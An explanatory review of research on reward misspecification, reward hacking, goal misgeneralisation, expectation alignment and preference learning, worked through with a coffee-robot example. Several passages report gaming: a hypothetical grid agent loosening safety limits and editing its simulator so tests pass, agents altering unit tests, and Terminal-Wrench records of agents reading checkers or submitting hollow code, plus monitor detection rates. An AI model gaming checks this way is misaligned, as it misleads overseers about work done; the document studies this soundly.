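Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment they cite, in which an agent learned the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward inferred from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people who compulsively wash their hands. Patients start by resisting the urge for a minute and build up to longer periods. If the therapist earns reward for each short success and nothing more once the patient is cured, it has an incentive never to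 move the patient on to longer periods.

The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and his co-authors expect the same problem in larger environments with the two properties, but they have not proved it. They also think their definition of conflation is too strict for real cases.

Rewarding the means to a goal is harmless in principle if the reward is each action's exact advantage, which is its value minus the value of the best action in that state. The best action scores 0 and every other action scores less, so no loop can earn more than 0 and the optimal policies stay the same. The same paper describes experiments by Knox and colleagues in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. The cup problem returns if an error makes one step in a loop slightly positive.

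### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies A and B such that the first function gives A a higher return than B and the second gives B a higher return than A. If one function is a proxy for the other and no such pair exists, switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy return can never lower the true return.

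In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom with 1 each but omits the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

Rough reward values can also be harmless. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding each with 1 is safe. It becomes unsafe if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, because the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

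Once the robot may act at random, even the proxy whose only error is leaving out the kitchen becomes hackable. One robot cleans only the attic. Another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. The first robot scores 1 on the proxy and the second scores 0.5, but their true returns are 1 and 1.5.

The main theorem generalises this. It assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If the set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent. The three terms mean the following:

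- A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities.
- A reward function is trivial if all policies in the set get the same return.
- Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order.

The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum. The reward for each action in each state is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. If two reward functions weight these visits in genuinely different ways, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set of policies leaves room for that change.

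Restricting attention to good policies does not help, because the set of all policies within some margin of the best contains an open set. The set of nearly deterministic policies also contains one.

Many summaries, including the paper's own abstract, shorten the theorem to the claim that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This leaves out equivalent rewards. For example, doubling every reward is safe, and so is adding the potential-based hint for the coffee robot.

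The condition on the set of policies matters just as much. For a finite set, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof overlooked, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The result shows that such a proxy exists, but gives no reason to think the user's own proxy is one.

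A guarantee on a small set of policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable on just two policies, a trusted reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the proxy. This means the agent ends up no worse than the reference policy.

A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. With a cup bonus of 0.1, the coffee robot's reward is still hackable, because it gives 0.53 for looping forever and only 0.24 for picking up the cup at once but waiting until the twentieth step to deliver. Yet the policy that earns the most proxy reward is to deliver promptly.

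Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, since it also counts highly effective behaviour that the agent would never find. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. They saw none in the other four, but nine chosen settings cannot establish how common reward hacking is.

### How much would a safe objective have to say?

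An end-user can supply only limited information about what she wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower limit on how much of this information a very capable agent would need. A consequentialist objective scores only the outcome, regardless of the actions that led to it.

The paper compares two baselines. An untrained humanoid robot moving at random falls over, which is useless but does little damage. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Marklund and his co-authors call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two. In a simplified version of their model, where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, avoiding catastrophe requires at least

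(1/p) × D(v, q) bits

of information about the true reward. Here p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome at all, v is the required probability of a safe result, and q is the share of outcomes that are safe. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The 1/p appears because the objective has to cover many alternatives when most outcomes turn out to be unattainable.

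If v is 0.5 and one outcome in a hundred is safe, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs 2.3 million bits. A choice between two clips gives at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million choices. That is far too many for one household but conceivable for a company.

Marklund and his co-authors suggest that the numbers could be much larger, because describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and the agent might need millions or billions of them. But the formula counts the bits needed to identify any one safe outcome, and that number is small if many outcomes are safe. Their warning therefore depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare among those a powerful agent could produce. They argue for this rarity but do not measure it.

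The theorem makes other strong assumptions. The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then finds the best policy exactly. Whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is desirable. The true rewards of different outcomes are also independent, so an agent that learned the user likes coffee on the left of her desk would learn nothing about whether she likes it on the right. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, which still makes preferences less regular than real ones.

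A rough objective can still be useful if the agent does not optimize it too strongly. A theorem called Goldilocks' law shows this for an agent that is penalized for straying from a harmless baseline policy. Under a mild condition, even a very small amount of information about the true reward allows some proxy to do better than the baseline, provided the penalty is strong enough.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

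These failures all start with a reward that is wrong somewhere, but an agent can also go wrong when the reward is right. Suppose the coffee robot trains in an office where the user's desk is always the one by the window, and it earns its reward only for reaching her desk. It may learn to go to her desk or to go to the window, and both policies earn full reward throughout training. If it has learned to go to the window, it will take her coffee to somebody else when she moves to another desk.

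This is goal misgeneralisation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, following work by Langosco and colleagues, describes it as agents earning high reward in training but pursuing unintended objectives once deployed. It can be distinguished from reward hacking by applying the reward function to the bad behaviour. The looping robot scores very well, while the robot at the window scores nothing. Correcting the reward would therefore not help the robot at the window, but training it with the user at different desks might.

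A flawed reward and a wrongly learned goal can lead to the same visible failure. For example, some of Booth's experts wrote rewards that worked in the easier layout and failed in the harder one. An observer who saw only the successful training and the later failure could not tell which of the two was the cause.

### A prompt as a proxy

People who use language-model agents usually write a prompt rather than a reward function, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) argues that the prompt plays the same role. The user's intent includes options she has rejected and things she takes for granted, and the prompt conveys only some of this. The intent corresponds to the true reward and the prompt to the proxy, so an agent that satisfies every word of the prompt can still produce something the user would reject.

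Their examples come from everyday programming. A user who asks for fast code usually also wants code that people can maintain, but an agent that pursues speed hard enough will sacrifice maintainability. A user who asks for the highest possible test coverage may get tests that run every line and check nothing. Unit tests are normally a sign that a programmer has thought about whether the code works, but an agent can write passing tests without any such thought. An agent may also go along with an ambiguous request that it should have questioned, because its training rewarded agreeableness.

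The comparison is helpful, but the theorems do not carry over as easily as Belenky and his co-authors suggest. They cite a shortened form of Skalse's result that omits the case of equivalent rewards and the condition on the set of policies. A prompt also does not assign a number to every outcome, as a reward function does. Marklund and his co-authors point out in their 2026 paper that a trained model is not explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective when people use it, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. A language model can also use what it has learned about people to fill gaps in a prompt, whereas the coffee robot cannot fill in a missing rug penalty.

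Training and prompting can each contribute to the same failure. Marklund and his co-authors imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so the tests still pass. They compare this with reports of real agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark scores.

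Belenky and co-authors use Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded attempts at command-line tasks by three language models. It contains 3,632 attempts in which an agent earned the task's reward through an exploit, such as reading the checking program to extract the expected answers. In 2,243 attempts, the agent handed in a hollow implementation that passed the check without doing the work. Many automatic checks can therefore be satisfied without fulfilling their purpose. However, the prompts had told these agents to look for exploits, so the counts don't measure how often agents do this without being told to.

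The collection gives better evidence on how hard such exploits are to spot. Language models judged the recordings and flagged suspicious ones, at a threshold where they wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts. The judges caught 62% of the exploits when the recordings left out the instruction to cheat but kept the agent's written reasoning, and 44% when the recordings showed only the agent's commands and the results.

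## Why can an agent achieve the stated goal and still not do what the user wanted?

The user who added a bonus for picking up the cup had expected the robot to pick it up once and set off. According to Mechergui and Sreedharan, people choose every objective by imagining what the agent will do with it and settling on one they expect to lead to something they want. Their predictions depend on their task model, meaning their beliefs about how the agent and its surroundings work. If those beliefs are wrong, an agent can fully achieve the objective and still disappoint them.

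There is some evidence that people write instructions based on what they think the agent is like. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), participants wrote specifications of long tasks for a human and for an AI. Many assumed that an AI needs explicit, detailed control, so they set frequent check-ins and spelled out when it should stop following instructions and explore. These are beliefs about what an AI is like, whereas Mechergui and Sreedharan are mostly concerned with beliefs about what the agent's actions will do.

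### Tea from the top shelf

Mechergui and Sreedharan first worked out the idea for goals in their 2023 paper. In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good leaves, but she forgot to say so or never considered that the robot might use any others.

The stated goal is misaligned with the true goal if some sequence of actions in the agent's world achieves the stated goal but not the true one. If a user asks a robot for tea, asking her "is tea all you want?" would probably not help. She would never think to add that the tea must contain water, because she cannot picture tea without it. She could easily answer a question about water, so the robot's problem is knowing what to ask about.

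The robot gets this from a plan in which the user explains how she thinks it should proceed: fetch a ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot cannot climb ladders, so it cannot follow the plan, but the plan still contains information about her goal. The robot runs the plan through the user's task model and lists the facts that would be true at the end. The tea is made, it is made from good leaves, the ladder is by the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. Her true goal includes everything in the stated goal and nothing outside this list.

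If the robot can bring about the whole list by its own means, it does so and asks nothing. Otherwise it asks about the facts one at a time. To choose the order, it estimates how likely the user is to want each fact f, using a probability proportional to

exp(−β × |C − C_f|)

where C is the number of steps in her plan, C_f is the number of steps in the shortest plan (in her model) that achieves the stated goal together with f, and β measures how closely people keep to the shortest plan. If she only wanted tea, fetching a ladder would be a waste of effort. If she wanted good leaves, the ladder makes sense, so the robot considers good leaves likely. It also considers it likely that she wants the ladder used, because that would explain the extra steps equally well. Once she has said that she does not care about the ladder, the robot can look for another way to reach the good leaves. Over ten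 runs of this example it asked 4.2 questions on average, and never more than 8.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. They deleted one fact from each goal, and created a mistaken user by randomly deleting preconditions and side effects of actions, so that she believed more was possible than really was. In 13 of the problems, the robot asked nothing because it could achieve everything she expected to be true at the end. Of the other 12, eight were about stacking blocks or delivering packages, and in those it asked about 82% to 95% of the facts it could have asked about. In the last four, it asked about 28% to 61%. Most of the reduction in questions therefore came from the initial check, and the ordering of questions contributed much less.

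They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it. In the proof, the user's plan is one magical action that achieves everything. This gives the robot no guidance on how to proceed, so it has to solve an ordinary planning problem, which researchers already knew to be PSPACE-hard. Finding a plan that suits a mistaken user is therefore no easier than ordinary planning, but the proof doesn't show whether her mistakes make it harder.

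### From expectations to rewards

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) extends the account to reward functions and to tasks with chance events, and no longer needs a plan from the user. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe what the user wants by how often the agent should visit particular states. They measure this with a state's occupancy frequency, which is the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted by γ.

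On the short route, the coffee robot is on the rug at the second step and at the desk at the third, where the task ends. With γ = 0.9, the rug has a frequency of 0.9 and the desk 0.9² = 0.81. Weighting the rewards by these frequencies gives 0.81 − 0.9c, the same return for the short route as in the opening section.

An expectation consists of a set of states, a relation such as "=" or ">", and a number between 0 and 1. "Keep off the rug" becomes "the frequency of the rug = 0", and "bring the coffee to my desk" becomes "the frequency of the desk > 0". The remaining definitions build on these expectations:

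- A reward function is **human-sufficient** if every policy that the user thinks the agent might choose would, in her own task model, meet all her expectations.
- A human-sufficient reward function is **misspecified** if at least one policy that is optimal in the agent's model fails an expectation.
- A policy is **expectation-aligned** if it meets all her expectations in the agent's model.

The user in the earlier example wants the agent to avoid the rug but believes that the direct path runs along the hall. A reward of 1 at the desk is human-sufficient for her, but it is misspecified because the direct path actually crosses the rug. Going around the rug is expectation-aligned but earns less under her reward than the direct path, so to satisfy her, the agent must give up some of the reward she asked it to maximise.

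Mechergui and Sreedharan do not assume that people have lists of frequencies in their heads. They also say a user would not simply specify her expectations instead of a reward, because the list could be very long and she would leave out anything she considers impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table.

Some wishes are hard to express as frequencies, though. A robot that delivers one cup in a thousand meets the demand "more than 0". Whether it meets a stricter demand also depends on the route's length and the discount factor. If the desk's frequency has to be at least 0.7, the short route passes with 0.81 and the long one fails with 0.656, although both deliver the coffee every time. At γ = 0.99, the long route has a frequency of about 0.96 and passes too.

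### Two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that when a reward is misspecified, the right one may not exist. By their Theorem 1, there are user models, agent models and sets of expectations for which no reward function is both human-sufficient and correctly specified for the agent. They prove it with the example of the supervisor from the opening section who has confused the safe switch with the unsafe one.

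Say that she believes the left switch is the safe one, when it is really the right one.

| The agent gets a reward of 1 for | What she expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| pressing the left switch | it presses left and ends up safe | it presses left and ends up unsafe |
| pressing the right switch | it presses right and ends up unsafe | it presses right and ends up safe |
| being in the safe state | it presses left and ends up safe | it presses right and ends up safe |

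The first two rows illustrate the argument as Mechergui and Sreedharan intend it. But the third reward succeeds in both models because it leaves the choice of switch to the agent, which knows what the switches do.

The example therefore works only if rewards can depend on button presses and on nothing else. The paper's formal definition assigns rewards to actions taken in a state, but this doesn't rule out a reward in the safe state, even though it is an end state. The paper computes a state's frequency by adding up the actions the agent takes there, so if the agent could do nothing in the safe state, that frequency would always be 0, and no policy could count as having visited it. The safe state therefore needs at least a dummy action, such as waiting, and that action can be rewarded. In the paper's experiments, rewards depend only on the state, and in that setting the two switches do not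 support the theorem.

The theorem is still true. It is trivially true if the agent cannot meet the expectations, because then no reward can help. A less trivial example needs a user with a more unusual goal, such as giving rooms A and B each some chance of getting the only cup of coffee. Suppose she believes that the left button always sends the cup to A and that the right button sends it to either room with equal probability. In reality, the left button sends it to either room with equal probability, and the right button always sends it to B. Let l and r be the rewards for pressing left and right, and let a and b be the total discounted rewards that follow in rooms A and B.

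- In her model the robot must prefer the right button, so r + (a + b)/2 > l + a. This means that r − l > (a − b)/2.
- In reality it must prefer the left button, so l + (a + b)/2 > r + b. This means that r − l < (a − b)/2.

No reward function can satisfy both conditions, even though the robot can easily do what she wants.

Few household tasks look like that. In all of Mechergui and Sreedharan's experiments, the agent has to reach one goal state and avoid some others. For such tasks, a single reward function always works in both models, as long as each model contains some policy that meets the expectations. This function gives the goal state a reward of 1 and each state to be avoided a penalty so large that even the smallest chance of entering it outweighs any reward from the goal. With finitely many states and actions, such a penalty exists for each model, and the larger of the two works for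 both.

For the tasks they study, Mechergui and Sreedharan go too far in concluding that it no longer makes sense to speak of a true reward function, and that their theorem rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as a clue to the true one. The coffee drinker who thinks the direct path runs along the hall would accept a large penalty for crossing the rug, because it wouldn't change the delivery she pictures, though she has no reason to write one. The true reward exists, but neither she nor the agent knows it. Her wish to keep the rug clean, however, doesn't depend on where the path runs, which is a good reason for an agent to look for her expectations.

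### Asking only about conflicts

The algorithm in *Expectation Alignment* uses the reward the user wrote to infer which states she expects that the agent must visit and which it must never enter. It assumes that the agent has a copy of her task model.

Looking for very low and very high rewards would be unreliable. As Booth and colleagues found with their experts, people also reward steps that they hope will help the agent, and they may leave out whatever they take to be certain or impossible. The algorithm instead works out what her reward would lead to in her own model. If the reward is human-sufficient, and she expects the agent to behave optimally, then no optimal policy in her model enters a forbidden state. She would otherwise have rejected the reward. For the same reason, every optimal policy in her model visits every state she wants visited. This gives the agent two lists:

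- States that no optimal policy visits may be forbidden.
- States that every optimal policy visits may be wanted.

Both lists will usually be too long, but under these assumptions they miss nothing.

Linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum under linear constraints, draw up the lists. The unknowns are the frequencies x(s, a) with which the agent takes action a in state s. For every state s they have to satisfy

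Σ x(s, a) = start(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s)

The left-hand sum runs over the actions available in s, and start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others. T is the transition function in the user's model, so the right-hand sum counts discounted arrivals from other states. The agent therefore acts in a state as often as it arrives there. Another constraint fixes the total reward at the highest achievable value, which leaves only optimal policies.

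To test whether a state may be forbidden, the program adds a bonus for visiting it. If the best solution still never visits the state, no optimal policy visits it. To test whether a state may be wanted, another program bans visits to it. If no solution remains, every optimal policy visits that state. An 11 by 11 grid with one state per square needs about 240 of these tests.

The agent then uses its own model to solve another linear program, searching for a policy that avoids every state on the first list and visits every state on the second, with a penalty for each exception. If the policy needs no exceptions, the agent can start immediately. Otherwise, it asks the user about the exceptions, with questions such as "do I need to avoid this state?" or "do I need to visit it?" It makes the item a fixed requirement if the answer is yes and removes it from the list if the answer is no. It then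 plans again, and repeats this process until it finds a policy with no exceptions or establishes that none exists.

The coffee drinker may, for instance, believe that the hall leads straight to her desk, when there is actually a pantry in between. The hall and the desk go on the list of wanted states, and the rug and the pantry go on the list of possibly forbidden ones. The robot cannot reach the desk without crossing either the rug or the pantry. If it asks about the pantry and she does not mind, it delivers the coffee through the hall and the pantry, without ever needing to find out how she feels about the rug.

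The last program contains no reward, so all policies without exceptions are equally good, and the robot may wander about the hall before it delivers. The formula as printed also requires only that a wanted state have a frequency of at least 0, which holds even if the robot never leaves the coffee machine. A working version needs a small positive minimum.

### Small grids and a weak opponent

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world. In one, the robot could use a moving walkway that the user did not know about. In the others, the user had false beliefs about obstacles, doors, types of terrain or the paths through a maze. The results on the largest grid of each kind were as follows:

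| Task | Grid | Questions (average) | Time in seconds | Expectations violated by the baseline (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.42 |

The walkway task needed the most questions, but its average of 14.25 is only about 12% of the 121 squares. The puddle task took fewer questions on a larger grid, 2.44 at 11 by 11 compared with 5 at 7 by 7, so the number does not simply grow with grid size. It presumably depends more on how often the two models conflict along the way. Mechergui and Sreedharan report five random versions of each task and size, but five whole numbers cannot average 14.25, so the number of runs behind some of these figures is unclear.

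Fourteen questions would be a lot to ask a user for one coffee delivery, especially questions about individual squares. They might be acceptable if the agent could reuse the answers for every later delivery.

The last column describes a simplified version of inverse reward design. The original method infers a probability distribution over possible true rewards. Mechergui and Sreedharan skipped that step because it takes a lot of computation. Their version gave every state in the wanted list a high reward and every state in the forbidden list a negative reward, and found the best policy in the agent's model. This version could not ask questions, whereas their own method got perfect answers to its questions and therefore could not violate an expectation.

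Rewarding every state that the user expects the agent to pass through can also cause the loops described in the previous section, so some of the baseline's violations may have come from loops rather than false beliefs. The comparison shows that acting on the two lists without asking often goes wrong, but it provides little evidence about inverse reward design itself. A second comparison method, which asks about possible side effects, solved none of the tasks within 30 minutes. It had to treat every feature of the environment as unknown, which is its hardest setting.

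### When the reward fails in the user's own model

The algorithm protects a user who is wrong about the world, but it assumes she understands what her beliefs imply. Suppose that in the cup bonus example her task model is perfectly accurate, but she has not noticed that the robot can collect the bonus repeatedly. The optimal policy in her model is to stay at the machine, so the desk goes on the list of possibly forbidden states. Because the agent has the same model, it finds no conflict, asks her nothing, and never brings the coffee.

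This is a serious gap, because even Booth and colleagues' experts often overlooked how rewards add up. The general framework allows for such mistakes by including a separate "planning function" for the policies that the user thinks the agent will choose, but the algorithm assumes that these policies are optimal.

In an appendix, Mechergui and Sreedharan sketch, but do not test, a version that allows for more human error. The user may expect any policy whose probability, proportional to exp(β × return), is above some threshold. A state may then be forbidden if at least one of these policies avoids it, and wanted if at least one visits it. If the routes through the hall and across the rug are both above the threshold, the hall and the rug could each be forbidden or wanted. No policy can both visit and avoid a state, so the agent has to ask about each of them. Allowing for more human error is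 therefore likely to require more questions.

### Where would the user's model come from?

Both methods assume that the agent knows what the user believes. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) replace the single user model with a set of possible ones, but they still assume that the user answers correctly.

An agent might instead estimate her beliefs from her behaviour. This is difficult if it does not know what she wants either, because many combinations of a reward and a way of planning can explain the same behaviour, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out. One approach the paper describes is to watch people do tasks where the reward is already known, so that only their beliefs need estimating. A household robot might do this with chores whose purpose is obvious, but learning what someone believes about the hall would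 not show it what she believes about the cupboard.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies a similar idea to people who judge an agent's work after seeing only part of it. It represents the judge's beliefs as probabilities over the sequences of events that could have produced what she saw. From these it again computes discounted occupancy frequencies, which here measure how often she thinks each transition occurred. The paper then relaxes the assumption that anyone knows her beliefs exactly.

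People's beliefs about an agent also change as they watch it learn. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), observers of a robot learning a task formed views about its goals, knowledge, decision-making and learning. Early on, they often inferred that the robot lacked knowledge or was exploring its surroundings, but these inferences later almost disappeared. A user model estimated early in the learning process could therefore become out of date.

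### Wrong answers

In the grid experiments, a program looked up the correct answer to every question. Real users are less dependable, even about their own wishes. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) base *Asking Smarter Questions* on the observation that people can attend to only a few aspects of a task at once. Someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen may keep the knife away from the stove but forget about the people. When their robot asked which of two movements a person preferred, it also explained which aspects it was unsure about. In their user study, these explanations significantly improved the reward function the robot learned. A user's first answer may therefore reflect only the aspects she was thinking about.

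Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested language models on the goal alignment problem, with DeepSeek, another language model, playing the user. They generated 500 planning problems in which the user had two to four false beliefs about the starting situation and the agent was missing some of her goals. Each tested model received both task models and the user's plan, and had to name her complete goal. In the first experiment, the tested models could ask questions but were not told to, and none did. In the second, they were told to ask. The table gives the share of complete and correct answers, with the same wording of the final request in both experiments.

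| Domain | Gemma, without asking | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, without asking | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped Gemma a great deal with stacking blocks and made little difference elsewhere. In four of the five domains, Qwen did worse after asking. One likely reason is that both models more often added goals the user did not have. The share of Qwen's answers with added goals rose from an average of 11% to 36%.

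The simulated user, DeepSeek, behaved oddly. It had the true goals but no description of the task, and it sometimes included false statements in its answers, such as that the goals in the problem file were complete. At other times it listed every goal outright, which a person who had left some out because they seemed too obvious would be unlikely to do. The experiment therefore shows that asking the user can leave an agent worse off, but not how often this would happen with people.

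Sikes and Sreedharan also set a harder task than the agent faces. They counted an answer as correct only if it named the true goal exactly, with nothing extra. The 2023 algorithm doesn't need the exact goal, because a plan that achieves more than the user wanted still satisfies her. An extra goal does harm only if the agent can't achieve it together with the others, or if achieving it takes too many resources.

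### Mistaken requests in real use

Constructed problems cannot show how often false beliefs spoil real requests. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined conversations between programmers and coding agents and judged about 47% of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. The agent recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. It mostly followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification.

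In one example, a program stops with an error because it cannot find a package. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. The user concludes that the package is missing and asks the agent to reinstall it. Reinstalling it does what she asked but does not fix the error.

The 47% includes instructions that only leave something out, so it doesn't measure how often users hold false beliefs. In 89.4% of the flawed cases, Ruan and colleagues found good evidence that the user's state of mind was involved, but that category includes preferences and limited information as well as mistaken assumptions. These figures are the best available indication that the problem is common outside the laboratory, but they cover only programming.

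The researchers also built 390 test scenarios in which the user's request rests on a false belief. Each model proposed one solution directly and another after being told to infer what the user believed and what sort of person she was. Making these inferences first improved the solutions in most cases. GPT-5.6-Sol gained an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale, and it scored 37.5 this way, compared with 26.0 when given a general instruction to reason step by step. When the researchers supplied a different user's beliefs, average performance fell for every model tested, so the benefit seems to depend on getting the actual user's beliefs right.

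Language models wrote the scenarios and graded the solutions, although human graders largely agreed with the scores. A more important limit is that every user in the test was mistaken. An agent that distrusted all requests would have scored well, and the scores don't measure how often it would overrule a user who knew what she was asking for.

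## Can the agent infer the goal from what the user does?

A user who would never think to write down a rug penalty may still walk round the rug when she fetches her coffee, and a robot that watches her could infer that she wants the rug kept clean. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for the reward function behind a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy.

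Ng and Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000. Economists had already spent more than a decade on a very similar one, because they want to predict how people will respond to changes such as a new car tax. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of is Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

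### One walk, many rewards

Suppose first that the user always takes the best route by her own reward function, with a discount factor of 0.9. From her walk round the rug, the robot can infer only that her rug penalty is at least 0.171, so it could be 0.2 or 200. Her reward might also be zero everywhere, which would make every route optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell acknowledged this ambiguity in their original paper.

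Potential-based hints add to the ambiguity. They never change which policies are optimal, so the robot cannot determine from the user's behaviour whether the reward it has inferred contains one. This does no harm while actions keep leading to the same outcomes. But if the robot has stored the hint as a reward for particular actions, that reward depends on where those actions used to lead, and it can mislead the robot once they lead somewhere else.

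In an extreme case from Rawat and Rust, the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the user takes it. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly, whatever she wants. A robot with this reward would copy her old movements even after her desk had moved.

One remedy is to watch the user in two environments that work differently enough, which can determine the user's reward function up to a constant. Another is to fix one reward in advance, for example by assuming that standing still has a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is false, the inferred rewards are wrong even though the model still fits everything the user did.

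### A user who sometimes picks the worse route

Real people do not always take the best route. The usual user model therefore makes them noisily rational, which means that better options are more likely but never certain:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all options

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the user picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best option.

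Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 that the user minds the rug, where minding it means a penalty of 0.5. It assumes β = 5 and sees her take the long route.

| | Return across the rug | Return round it | Probability that she goes round |
|---|---|---|---|
| She minds the rug | 0.36 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| She does not mind it | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.32 |

Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she minds:

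0.3 × 0.81 / (0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.32) ≈ 0.52

This is enough to change the robot's own route. At 0.3, crossing the rug has an expected return of 0.81 − 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.675, slightly more than the 0.656 for going round. At 0.52, the return from crossing drops to about 0.57, so the robot goes round.

The size of the update depends heavily on β. The same walk raises the probability to 0.35 if β is 1 and to 0.91 if β is 20.

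The inference also depends on what the user believes. If she wrongly thought that the short route was blocked, she would have gone round whether or not she minded the rug. Both entries in the last column become 1, and the probability that she minds the rug stays at 0.3. A robot that does not account for her mistake still raises it to 0.52 after one walk and 0.88 after three, even though these walks are no evidence that she minds the rug.

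The robot can guard against this error by allowing for the possibility that she is mistaken about the route. If it considers her equally likely to think the route is open or blocked, the probability it assigns to her disliking treading on the rug never rises above 0.40, however often she goes round. This is because a long unbroken run of detours is better evidence that she thinks the route is blocked than that she dislikes the rug.

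Economists and computer scientists use the same formula but explain the noise differently. According to Rawat and Rust, economists assume that people choose optimally for reasons the observer cannot fully see. An early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning instead treats the noise as error. The difference matters if the robot sees her cross the rug one morning. She may have been in a hurry, which the robot should take into account on similar mornings, or she may not have been paying attention.

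### Comparing two answers

Instead of watching the user act, the agent can show her two examples of behaviour and ask which she prefers. With only two options, the noisy-rational model becomes the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Here R is the total reward of each example, and β is absorbed into its scale. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If the robot shows the user one delivery across the rug and one around it, her choice is exactly as strong evidence of her goal as the walk in the table, because the probabilities are the same. A recording also has the advantage of showing her that the short route is open. But she may judge a recording by where the robot ends up, and the software then wrongly infers that a means to her goal is the goal itself, as Marklund and colleagues showed.

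Comparisons are especially useful when nobody could write a reward function. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is the correct one, but a reader can still say which she likes better.

Companies train language models on many such choices. They first fit a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer, so that people's recorded choices are as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

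Lambert lists several assumptions in this procedure that often fail. People's preferences shift while they label a long series of examples, yet the software treats each label as independent. How an interface displays the options influences which one people choose. The reward model also reduces everything people care about to one number.

Training on a flawed reward model makes its flaws worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the reward as a mixture, αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer really is and s is a feature that people happened to reward. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. A small λ means a weak penalty for moving away from the original probabilities.

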